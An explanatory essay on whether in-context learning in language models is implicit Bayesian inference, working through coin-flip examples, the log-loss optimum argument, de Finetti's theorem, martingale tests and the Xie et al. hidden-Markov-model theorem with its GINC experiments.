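# Does implicit Bayesian inference explain in-context learning?

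## In-context learning and the Bayesian account of it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better because its prompt contains examples of the task, while its weights stay the same. A language model takes in a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Developers set them beforehand, during pretraining, by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model better predicts a very large body of text.

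*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. The first line of the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", the next is "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the last breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigns the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't name the task. On its own, "Marie Curie was" could just as well continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", but the two earlier lines make a nationality the natural next word.

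*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) made the term "in-context learning" well known. Brown et al. typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its 2,048-token window, and never updated its weights. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and it rose more in larger models. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

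The Bayesian account is one answer to that question. Roughly, the training text contains many kinds of documents, and it is uncertain which kind a given prompt belongs to. Each further example in the prompt makes some kinds more probable and others less, and the model's predictions shift to match.

### Definitions, with two coins

Suppose that every training document arises in two steps. Some process first draws a latent task θ, an unobserved variable that fixes what kind of document this will be, and then draws the tokens given θ. (Xie and colleagues call θ a concept. For the Curie prompt it would be something like the pattern of short encyclopedia biographies.) The probability p(θ) that a task has before anyone reads the prompt is the task prior. Together the two steps define the pretraining mixture, in which a whole sequence x has the probability

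p(x) = Σ p(θ) p(x | θ), summed over all tasks θ.

Reading a prompt changes the probabilities of the tasks. Bayes' rule gives the new ones, the posterior:

p(θ | prompt) = p(θ) p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt).

To forecast the next token, take each task's own forecast, weight it by that task's posterior probability, and add up. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(next | prompt) = Σ p(θ | prompt) p(next | θ, prompt), again summed over θ.

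*A Research Question*, an undated research note, contains about the simplest case in which all of this can be worked out by hand. The two tasks can be pictured as two coins, one that lands heads with probability 2/3 and one that does so with probability 1/3. For each training sequence, someone picks one of the coins with equal probability and flips it many times. The model receives only the flips.

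Now suppose the prompt is three heads and then a tail. The heads-heavy coin produces that string with probability (2/3)³ × 1/3 = 8/81, and the tails-heavy coin with probability (1/3)³ × 2/3 = 2/81. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 for the heads-heavy coin, so its posterior probability is 0.8. The predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

| Flips so far | Odds on the heads-heavy coin | Its posterior probability | Forecast of heads |
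|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| HH | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| HHH | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| HHHT | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters, not the order of the flips. Statisticians call such sequences exchangeable because they have the same probability in every order. The forecast always stays between 1/3 and 2/3, however lopsided the prompt. This prompt is well specified because one of the coins in the prior generated it. With more flips from that coin, the forecast would settle on the coin's true probability. A prompt of flips from a fair coin would be misspecified because the prior doesn't include a fair coin.

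Two measures of error complete the list. Log loss is −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred; it is what pretraining minimises. With a forecast of 0.6, a head costs 0.51 and a tail 0.92 (in natural logarithms). The KL divergence from p to q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)], summed over possible next tokens x,

is the expected extra log loss from predicting with q when p is true. A model that read the raw frequency of heads off the prompt would forecast 0.75 after HHHT, and would lose an extra 0.054 on average at that point. Averaging this quantity over all the prompts that the pretraining mixture produces gives the model's Bayes gap.

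A third predictor starts from a different prior, under which every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. Its posterior predictive probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which is 0.67 after HHHT. This predictor is also Bayesian, but its prior is wrong for these training data, which adds 0.010 to its loss. Two Bayesian predictors can therefore disagree about the same four flips, so calling a model Bayesian is not very informative unless we specify the prior.

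### Where the account came from

The argument predates its use for language models. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) makes it for memory-based meta-learning, in which a network with a memory trains on many tasks so that it can later adapt to a new one with its weights fixed. The network is given only sequences, not θ, but the strategy with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture over tasks, so a well-trained network should behave "as if" it had a probabilistic model of its environment. The hard calculation is amortized, meaning that the network does it once, in training, and reuses the result on every later prompt.

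Xie and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2021. In their set-up, each latent task is a hidden Markov model, a random process whose visible tokens depend on unobserved states, and they assume that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Prompts do not look like the documents in that distribution, however. A biography runs from name to nationality to occupation, whereas the Curie prompt jumps from a nationality to another name. Their theorem gives conditions under which the posterior picks out the right task despite this difference.

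Later that year, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. They chose a prior, sampled artificial datasets from it, hid one label in each, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict the hidden label from the rest. On Gaussian processes, a family of random functions whose posterior predictive has an exact formula, the network's curves were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The experimenters knew the prior because they had specified it, but nobody has specified one for the text used to train language models, and much of the later disagreement comes from that difference.

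### Four claims under one name

The phrase "implicit Bayesian inference" has come to cover four claims that need separate evidence:

1. The claim about the optimum: the predictor with the lowest possible log loss on the pretraining mixture is the posterior predictive.
2. The claim about behaviour: a particular trained model's outputs match the posterior predictive of a prior specified in advance.
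3. The claim about mechanism: the model internally represents and updates something that works as a posterior over tasks.
4. The claim about the data: in-context learning arises because the training data have latent task structure.

The claim about the optimum follows mathematically from the definition of log loss in a few lines, so no experiment on a trained network could refute it. But its conditions may not hold. If training minimised the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of log loss, the best forecast after HHHT would be 1 rather than the posterior predictive of 0.6, because heads is more likely than tails.

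An experiment can refute the claim about behaviour if the experimenter first fixes the prior, then computes the forecast it implies and compares that with the model's forecast. Under a fifty-fifty prior on the two coins, a model that forecasts 0.75 after HHHT fails, and so does one that forecasts 0.67, even though 0.67 is correct under another prior.

This claim does not follow from the one about the optimum, since a trained network need not reach the optimum. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) defend the Bayesian account, but in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* they give one reason a network can fall short. Their transformers have no information about position and combine inputs by weighted averages, so they cannot count repeated inputs. In the coin example, HHHT and HHHHHHTT are both three quarters heads, but the odds are 4 to 1 after the first and 16 to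 1 after the second, so the correct forecasts are 0.60 and 0.65. A network that can register only the proportion must give the same forecast for both, however much it is trained.

Trained models match Bayesian predictions to varying degrees. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a close match for a transformer whose training prior contained only two, five or ten alternatives, few enough to make the exact Bayesian answer easy to compute. Results for general-purpose language models are more mixed. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips to seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and compared their forecasts with the posterior predictive for a uniform prior on the coin's bias. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to one half and larger ones often overshot towards 0 or 1. In *Enough Coin Flips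 Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result, broadly Bayesian updating from priors that leaned towards heads. But they got their best fit by letting older flips count for less, with a discount rate that they fitted to each model afterwards. They also used a sequence whose bias changed halfway through, where discounting old flips is sensible. The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their summaries, because only Samanta and colleagues compared the models with a prior fixed beforehand.

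One test of the Bayesian account does not depend on a particular prior. If the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, then sampling the next flip from a Bayesian predictor's forecast and adding it to the data should not change the forecast on average. After HHHT the forecast is 0.6. A sampled head moves it to 0.630 and a sampled tail to 0.556, and 0.6 × 0.630 + 0.4 × 0.556 is 0.6 again. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) checked this condition, called the martingale property, in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It found violations in certain settings, particularly over long runs of sampled data, and concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. The hypothesis did fail in those settings as a claim about behaviour on exchangeable data. The violations do not refute the claim about the optimum, because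 order matters in ordinary text, and an ideal predictor of ordinary text might not treat a list of flips as exchangeable.

The claim about mechanism requires that some quantity inside the model track the posterior, and that altering this quantity change the model's forecasts. Even perfect predictions would not establish this, because a lookup table with 2,047 entries can return the exact posterior predictive for every prompt of up to ten coin flips without containing a posterior over coins. Wei (2025), in *Bayes-filtered transformers*, describes the idealised network as "Bayesian by construction, even though it never explicitly represents a posterior".

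Outputs can also mislead because a single forecast can fit more than one prior. A forecast of 0.6 fits both the two-coin prior after HHHT and the uniform prior after two heads and a tail. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) make the general point that different posteriors can yield identical predictions. They get much richer evidence by having the model generate long continuations and inferring the prior and posterior from them, though this evidence still comes from outputs.

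Researchers who want to support the claim about mechanism therefore have to examine the network's internals. Ortega and colleagues did so with a small recurrent network trained to predict coin tosses. Plotted in two dimensions, its memory states formed a lattice much like that of a predictor that stores only the number of heads and the number of tails, which are enough to determine the posterior. The training loss does not require such a compact memory, however, and Ortega and colleagues note that training runs from different starting points can produce different memory structures. More recently, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports internal task representations whose mixing weights approximately track the posterior on sequences like those in training. These findings are about particular networks and could not have been deduced from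 the loss function.

The remaining claim is that latent task structure in the training data causes in-context learning. It would count against this claim if models learned in context after training on data without that structure, or failed to after training on data with it. The claim about the optimum cannot settle this either. For a model trained on flips of a single fair coin, the posterior predictive still exists and is still optimal, but it is 0.5 after every prompt, so there is nothing to learn in context. With real text, it remains unclear which features of the data produce in-context learning and how much the architecture contributes.

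Xie and colleagues have direct evidence on this from a small synthetic dataset called GINC. Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, both learned in context after training on it, and when the experimenters varied the data, they found that its latent structure was crucial. This suggests that in-context learning depends on the data rather than on anything special about transformers. But larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the structure of the data alone does not explain. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on this work lists architecture, training objective and scale among the effects that the framework leaves out.

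### The dispute

Defenders of the account think it counts as an explanation because it predicts results that would otherwise be surprising. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained a network only on step functions, and it produced smooth curves. The posterior predictive requires this, because an average over many possible steps is smooth. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) credits the Bayesian view with explaining why in-context learning is efficient on familiar families of tasks and fragile elsewhere.

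Some critics say the Bayesian account is true of any model that predicts well and therefore explains nothing about in-context learning in particular. Others say it is false, as Falck and colleagues do, or too weak, as Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) do in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks*. A claim that could not be false cannot also have failed a test, so the two groups must be objecting to different claims. The objection that the account is false fits the claim about behaviour, whereas triviality is a fair charge against the claim about the optimum.

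*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) notes that researchers have variously described models trained on synthetic data as approximating Bayesian learners, as approximating gradient descent (the step-by-step error reduction used in training), and as switching between algorithms. The gradient descent account is a hypothesis about mechanism. On some tasks, a network could run gradient descent internally and still produce predictions that match a Bayesian posterior predictive, in which case both descriptions would be correct.

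## The argument that the account is trivially true

The charge of triviality comes down to an argument with five premises:

1. The training data are a mixture over latent tasks.
2. Training minimises log loss.
3. The predictor that minimises log loss on a mixture is the mixture's posterior predictive.
4. A well-trained model is close to that minimiser.
5. Whatever holds of every good predictor explains nothing about any one of them.

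The first four premises imply that a well-trained language model predicts much as a Bayesian would, and the fifth makes this conclusion an objection to the account. In *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), who support the account, call their own central observation "tautological" and credit it to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, whose work predates large language models by decades. They consider it an advantage that the observation does not depend on the architecture.

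The premise about mixtures is true of any distribution over documents, because any distribution can be written as a mixture with a single component, or as one in which every document is its own component. The premise is informative about text only if someone specifies the components. The premise about log loss is true of pretraining, though developers usually then train their models on other objectives, such as rewards for whole answers.

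### From log loss to the posterior predictive

Let c be the part of a document that the model has already read and x the next token, both drawn from the pretraining mixture p. The model's forecast is q(x | c), and its expected log loss after c is

−Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c), summed over all possible next tokens x.

Adding and subtracting log p(x | c) inside the sum splits this loss in two:

−Σ p(x | c) log p(x | c) + Σ p(x | c) log [p(x | c) / q(x | c)].

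The first term is the entropy of the next token, which is the loss that remains even for a predictor that knows p exactly. It does not contain q, so training cannot reduce it. The second term is the KL divergence from p to q. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t:

−KL = Σ p log (q / p) ≤ Σ p (q / p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0.

Equality holds only when q(x | c) = p(x | c) for every x, so p(x | c) is the unique forecast with the lowest expected loss. A model that can set its forecast separately for each context can reach the minimum in every context at once.

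Tasks have played no part so far. They enter when we write out the conditional probability using the definition of the mixture:

p(x | c) = p(c, x) / p(c) = Σ p(θ) p(c | θ) p(x | θ, c) / p(c) = Σ p(θ | c) p(x | θ, c).

The last expression is the posterior predictive, so for data from a mixture, the true conditional distribution of the next token and the posterior predictive are the same distribution. Ortega and colleagues reached this result by applying the same reasoning to whole sequences, and Müller and colleagues give it for single predictions.

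In the earlier coin example, the predictor that copies the raw frequency has an expected loss of 0.727 after HHHT. Of this, 0.673 is entropy, and only the remaining 0.054 comes from the predictor's error.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) applies the split to each position in the sequence. In the two-coin mixture, the average entropy is 0.693 for the first flip, 0.687 for the second and 0.682 for the third, and it falls towards 0.637, the entropy of a flip when the coin is known. A model at the minimum must match these values, so its predictions must improve as the sequence goes on. If the statistics of the data do not drift along the sequence, the average entropy cannot rise with more context. Riechers and colleagues define in-context learning as this fall in loss, and call it "mathematically inevitable" for a model that succeeds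 at its training objective. Their definition is broader than learning a task from examples, since the loss also falls when a model only recognises what language a document is in.

This argument doesn't guarantee that a real network reaches the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the result for infinite model capacity and infinite pretraining data, and Aswadi and colleagues also assume perfect optimisation. Small networks trained on artificial data can come close. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) found that their largest models fell short by less than 0.01 bits per token. The KL term also weights contexts by how often they occur in training, so it can be small even when the network's predictions are far from the Bayesian ones in very rare contexts.

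### Every predictor is Bayesian for some prior

A stronger version of the argument does without the premises about training. Take any next-token predictor q, however bad. Multiplying its forecasts together gives a probability for every whole sequence:

Q(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) q(x₂ | x₁) … q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

We can treat each complete sequence as its own latent task, which produces that sequence with certainty and has a prior probability equal to the sequence's probability under Q. After a prefix c, Bayes' rule eliminates every sequence that does not begin with c and divides the probabilities of the others by Q(c). The posterior predictive probability of x is the total posterior probability of the sequences that begin with c followed by x, which is Q(c, x) / Q(c) = q(x | c). Bayesian inference therefore reproduces the original predictor exactly for every prefix to which that predictor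 gives a positive probability.

Consider a predictor of two coin flips that follows the gambler's fallacy. It gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first flip. On the second flip, it gives heads a probability of 0.1 after a head and 0.8 after a tail.

| Sequence | Prior | Posterior after H | Posterior after T |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.1 | 0 |
| HT | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.9 | 0 |
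| TH | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| TT | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0 | 0.2 |

After a head, the only remaining sequence with heads in second place is HH, and its posterior probability is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1, the same as the gambler's forecast. This predictor follows Bayes' rule exactly, even though it would be a poor choice for a real coin.

Statisticians know this well. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends the construction to infinite sequences, and Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, base an approach to statistics on it. Their forecaster chooses forecasts directly, without writing down a prior, and they hold that such a forecaster is Bayesian whatever the distribution of the data. But *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (2026) argues that forecasts are often estimates of an unknown distribution,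 and that they should not then be called "predictive distributions". A language model's outputs are arguably such estimates, since training fits them to an unknown distribution of text.

Whichever usage one prefers, calling a model Bayesian rules nothing out if it leaves both the tasks and the prior open. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate the martingale property, but so does the gambler. Before seeing either flip, it gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first and 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38 on the second. Falck and colleagues infer from such violations that a model is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". That inference is too strong, because the gambler conditions a coherent joint distribution, even though its forecasts can't come from a prior over coins.

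### Naming the prior in advance

One way to make the account non-trivial is to specify the prior in advance, as the claim about behaviour requires. Feder and Urbanke do this with transformers trained on artificial sources. They calculate the Bayesian forecast from only the family of sources and the prior over it, and call this forecast a "quantitative, falsifiable reference".

In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each token stands for a pair of symbols, each with eight possible values. The two symbols follow separate Markov chains, so each depends only on its own previous value, and a fixed table maps the 64 possible pairs to 64 labels. At test time, they shuffled the labels without any signal to the model. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior still decodes the labels with the old table and predicts as if the decoded symbols followed two separate chains, which they no longer do. Its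 excess loss therefore persists however long the sequence gets. For one setting, they calculated a permanent excess loss of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor's excess loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

This result is hard to dismiss as true of any good predictor, because the transformer predicted badly. A simpler method that treated the 64 labels as one Markov chain would eventually have learned the shuffled source. The transformer instead made the same kind of error as a Bayesian predictor with the training prior, and its error was almost exactly the same size.

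A prior specified in advance can also fail to fit a model's predictions. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) enumerated 86 million short programs for a tiny computer, gave shorter programs a higher prior probability, and computed the exact posterior predictive distribution for tasks built from these programs. General-purpose language models answered up to 92% of the queries correctly. But of the 46 model configurations that exposed their probabilities, 45 were further from that distribution than a predictor that always gives the three possible symbols equal probability.

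Ozelim and Zenil do not take this as evidence of irrationality, because the prompts never told the models which prior to use, and a model could be updating correctly from a different one. But they do work out how little probability that prior would have to give the true sequence. If a Bayesian's prior gives the true sequence a probability w, its total log loss on that sequence cannot exceed log (1/w), because the probabilities it assigns to the successive terms multiply to at least w. In 86.7% of 23,998 trajectories, the models lost more than 10 bits, so any prior that would make those forecasts Bayesian must have given the truth less than one chance in 1,024. The sequences were too short to exclude every such prior, but the bound limits which priors can support the claim that the models are Bayesian.

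### De Finetti's theorem

The prior can also stay open if we restrict what counts as a task. In the gambler's case a task was an entire sequence, so learning the task meant nothing more than watching the sequence happen. Suppose instead that, once we know the task, the observations are independent draws from one distribution, as the flips of a single coin are. A sequence of n flips with h heads then has the probability

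p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dπ(θ),

where θ is the coin's bias and π is the prior over biases. Only the number of heads and the number of tails appear on the right, so the flips are exchangeable.

De Finetti proved the converse. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) states the theorem for observations of any kind. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the observed frequencies converge with probability one to a limiting distribution, which can differ from one sequence to the next. The observations behave exactly as though someone had first drawn this distribution from a prior and then sampled from it independently. The joint distribution of the sequence uniquely determines the prior.

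Suppose the first N flips of a coin contain K heads. Because the flips are exchangeable, every arrangement of those heads is equally likely, so the first few flips behave like balls drawn without replacement from an urn with K heads among N balls. If N is very large, putting the balls back makes almost no difference, so the first few flips behave like independent flips of a coin with bias K/N. As N grows, K/N converges, and the distribution of its limit is the prior.

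The sequence must be infinite. If an urn holds one ball marked H and one marked T, drawing both gives HT or TH with probability 0.5 each. The order is uninformative, yet no prior over coins produces these probabilities, because any coin has some chance of landing the same way twice.

Fortini and Petrone also give two conditions under which a predictor's forecasts define an exchangeable sequence:

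- The forecast must depend on what has been observed and not on its order.
- At every point, the probability of seeing A next and then B must equal the probability of B and then A.

Gupta and colleagues' best fit discounts older flips, which violates the first of these. The second is easier to overlook. Consider a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.9 when heads are ahead, 0.1 when tails are ahead and 0.5 when they are level. Its forecasts depend only on the counts. But after one head, it gives "heads, then tails" a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "tails, then heads" a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. No prior over coins yields these forecasts, so this version of the claim that a predictor is Bayesian can be false.

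A prior of this kind need not describe an actual event. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn whose contents are fixed but unknown. Nobody drew the contents at random, and the prior represents only what the forecaster knows. Similarly, exchangeable forecasts from a language model would imply a prior over tasks without showing that any person or part of the network ever selected a task.

Because order matters in ordinary text, Ye and colleagues apply the theorem to larger units, such as question-and-answer pairs, and say they don't expect exchangeability to hold for tokens. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) also acknowledges that text is not exchangeable at the level of syntax, and connects the theorem to a document's topic instead. Even with larger units, a transformer that has information about position does not automatically treat them as exchangeable. Ye and colleagues tried to make it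 do so by changing the training data, adding a penalty to the loss, and changing which earlier items the network could attend to. The last method worked best. The claim they call a tautology therefore depends on exchangeability, which a trained network can fail to satisfy.

Weaker conditions allow order to matter. Aswadi and colleagues use a theorem of Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about sequences whose probability depends only on the first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other symbol. If every symbol keeps recurring, such a sequence is a mixture of Markov chains, and the latent task is the table of transition probabilities.

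Decision theory has a parallel in the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. With the two coins, a forecast of 0.75 is inadmissible because a forecast of 2/3 has a lower expected loss whichever coin is in use. Every forecast between 1/3 and 2/3 is optimal for some pair of weights on the coins. Wald's theorem therefore excludes forecasts outside this range, but it doesn't determine which forecast within it a model ought to make.

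### What an optimum can explain

The weakest of the five premises is that a property of every good predictor explains nothing about any one of them. Every free-floating soap bubble minimises its surface area for the air it holds, which explains why bubbles are round, though not why one is bigger than another. Xie and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss can differ in how well they learn in context. The claim about the optimum cannot explain that difference, but it may still explain why next-token predictors learn in context at all.

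Riechers and colleagues defend this view outright. They argue that in-context learning follows from the objective and the data whatever the architecture, and is not an "exotic emergent property". In one experiment they drew half the sequences from a source in which "Mr." came before "Dursley", and half from a source in which it came before "Wonka". Until a name had appeared in the sequence, a model's prediction after "Mr." was uncertain, but from then on it predicted the same name with confidence. Researchers often attribute this behaviour in transformers to induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A recurrent network, which has no attention, went through the same abrupt improvement during training. Either network would benefit from predicting the earlier name because the data come from a mixture of sources, and induction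 heads are the mechanism a transformer uses to do so.

The Bayesian account also predicts how a model's performance would change if its training data were different, as an explanation should. Riechers and colleagues show that a model's loss on one task depends on all the other tasks in its training data. If a model trains only on a fair coin, its best expected loss on that coin is 0.693 at every flip. If the training data also contain coins with biases of 1/4 and 3/4, equally often, the best predictor's expected loss on the fair coin rises from 0.693 before any flips to 0.707 after one and 0.714 after two, because the first flips can make a biased coin look more likely. The loss falls again only once there are enough flips to identify the fair coin. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on collections of coins like this one and found the predicted curves. With three coins, the excess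 loss on the fair one eventually shrinks exponentially, but with very many, the excess loss averaged over all the coins is about 1/(2n) after n flips. Feder and Urbanke report a similarly close match when they compare models trained on two different priors.

Critics could reply that the Bayesian description is unnecessary here. The counterfactuals follow from the conditional distribution of the next token, which can be calculated from the joint distribution without mentioning tasks. Riechers and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that the necessity of in-context learning follows "even more simply" from minimising the loss than from internal beliefs about hidden states. Describing the data as a mixture of tasks is still useful because it shows which changes to the training data matter for which prompts. For example, adding a coin with a bias of 0.6 would change the forecasts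 after a prompt that contains a head, but adding a coin that always lands tails would not, since the prompt rules that coin out. The usefulness of the description still leaves open whether anything in the network corresponds to a task.

The opposing view is that low loss leaves too much undetermined. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that some desirable qualities of language models do not follow from good statistical generalisation and need a separate theory. They argue this because the models are non-identifiable, meaning that the loss does not single out one model. Applying the point to in-context learning, Ujváry and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is the best strategy on prompts like the training data, but note that pretraining only weakly constrains what a model does on other prompts. Riechers and colleagues limit their argument to prompts like the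 training data and leave other prompts for future work. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how much of in-context learning it covers.

Explaining why networks differ requires a theory that describes more than the optimum. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) adds a second prior, over predictors, and treats training as approximately Bayesian. The network starts with a bias towards some predictors, each of them Bayesian, and shifts between them as the training data accumulate. To predict how a particular network will behave, the paper assumes that loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, and that the architecture and training procedure favour some predictors over others in a specified way. Unlike the claim about the optimum, either assumption could turn out to be wrong for a given network.

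## What the original theorem adds

The log-loss argument shows that an ideal model's forecast after a prompt is p(next | prompt) under the training distribution, but not that this forecast is the answer the prompt's writer wanted. Few-shot prompts, like the Curie prompt, jump between unrelated examples in a way that ordinary documents rarely do. Each example adds another jump, so a long prompt is extremely improbable under every concept, including the right one. An ideal predictor might treat the jumps as evidence for some other concept and answer accordingly.

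The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is a standard result on when a posterior settles on the right answer. It typically assumes that the observations are independent or come from the distribution that the model describes, but neither holds here. Xie and colleagues prove that the posterior can still settle on the right concept if the examples carry enough evidence to outweigh the jumps between them.

### Hidden Markov models and prompts

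A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random through a series of hidden states, each of which emits a token. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state. In a biography, one state might be Einstein's name, which emits "Albert Einstein", and another his nationality, which emits "German".

The concept θ fixes the transition probabilities. Under one concept, a nationality usually follows a name, and under another, a birthplace does. The probability of a document is a sum over all the paths h through the hidden states that could have produced it:

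p(x₁, …, xₘ | θ) = Σ p(h₁ | θ) p(x₁ | h₁) × Π p(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, θ) p(xₜ | hₜ), with the product running from t = 2 to m.

A prompt consists of n examples of k tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. The last token of each example is the answer, and the tokens before it are the input. All the examples share a single concept θ*, which determines the transitions between hidden states within each example. But the first hidden state of each example is independent of the last hidden state of the previous one.

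### How the posterior finds the right concept

To compare a wrong concept θ with the right one, take the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

r(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)].

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds on θ against θ* are the prior odds multiplied by exp(n r(θ)). If r(θ) converges to a negative number as the prompt gets longer, these odds shrink exponentially, and the wrong concept θ drops out of the posterior predictive.

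If the examples were independent under the hidden Markov model, r(θ) would simply converge to its expected value. They are not, because the hidden state at the end of one example affects the next. The delimiter limits this effect. Only a few hidden states can emit it, so the earlier examples can influence the next one only through which of those states the process is in. Xie and colleagues show that treating the examples as independent then changes the probability of each by at most a constant factor. This error recurs with every example, so it does not average out in a long prompt. In the limit,

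r(θ) < −[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ] + ε_start + ε_delim.

Here KLⱼ measures how badly θ predicts the j-th token of an example. It is the expected KL divergence from the prompt's distribution of that token to θ's prediction, given the earlier tokens of the same example. The term ε_start accounts for the unusual way examples begin. It equals log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability of any hidden state at the start of a document under the right concept. The term ε_delim accounts for the delimiter and grows as the probability of the delimiter states varies more across concepts and contexts.

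The theorem's distinguishability condition is that, for every wrong concept, the KL terms add up to more than the two errors combined. If it holds, then as the number of examples goes to infinity, the most probable answer under the training distribution becomes the most probable answer under the prompt's own task. The result concerns only the top answer, not the probabilities of the others.

Some invented numbers show why longer examples help. Suppose there are ten hidden states, all equally likely at the start of a document, so ε_start is log 10, or about 2.3. Let ε_delim be 0.4, and let each token of an example add 0.5 to the KL sum.

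| Tokens per example | Sum of KL terms | Errors | Upper limit on r(θ) | Guaranteed long-run fall in the odds on θ, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | +1.2 | none |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | +0.2 | none |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.7 | −1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.7 | −2.3 | 10-fold |

With five tokens per example, adding more examples does not guarantee that the right concept wins, because each one adds 2.5 units of evidence and up to 2.7 units of error. Longer examples add more evidence with the same error. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. With an upper limit of +0.2, r(θ) could still be negative, in which case the right concept would still win.

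Concepts that fail the condition have small KL terms, so they must make predictions similar to the right concept's. Xie and colleagues use this in two further theorems. Under some extra assumptions, the additional error from these concepts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

### The assumptions

The main result depends on four assumptions in particular:

- The model fits the training distribution exactly, even on prompts so rare in training that errors there would barely affect its average loss.
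- The prior includes the prompt's concept. The prompt is still misspecified as a whole, since no concept generated the jumps between examples.
- Under the right concept, every hidden state can follow every other. If a jump in the prompt were impossible under that concept, its posterior probability would be zero and no later example could restore it.
- The number of examples is unlimited. The theorem does not say how many are enough.

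There are also technical conditions on the delimiter, and the states in which examples begin must resemble those that normally follow a delimiter.

The theorem describes a probability distribution, not a network, so it doesn't involve transformers. Unlike the claim about the optimum, it doesn't hold for every training distribution. Its condition fails for some mixtures, and on some of those a perfect next-token predictor would answer few-shot prompts wrongly.

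Later theory relaxes some of these assumptions. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, keep the mixture of tasks but allow for a model trained on a finite sample of them. They bound the gap between the model's loss on training tasks and on new ones, and the bound shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. They also find that a heavy-tailed prior, which gives unusual tasks more probability, makes it easier to identify the right task when prompts differ from the training data, but makes generalisation worse when those data are limited.

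### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built the synthetic dataset GINC to match their theory. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair. The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next while the property changes. Five equally likely concepts differ only in how the properties follow one another. From these concepts, the researchers generated 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens, and trained transformers and LSTMs on them. The test prompts had up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length for both types of network.

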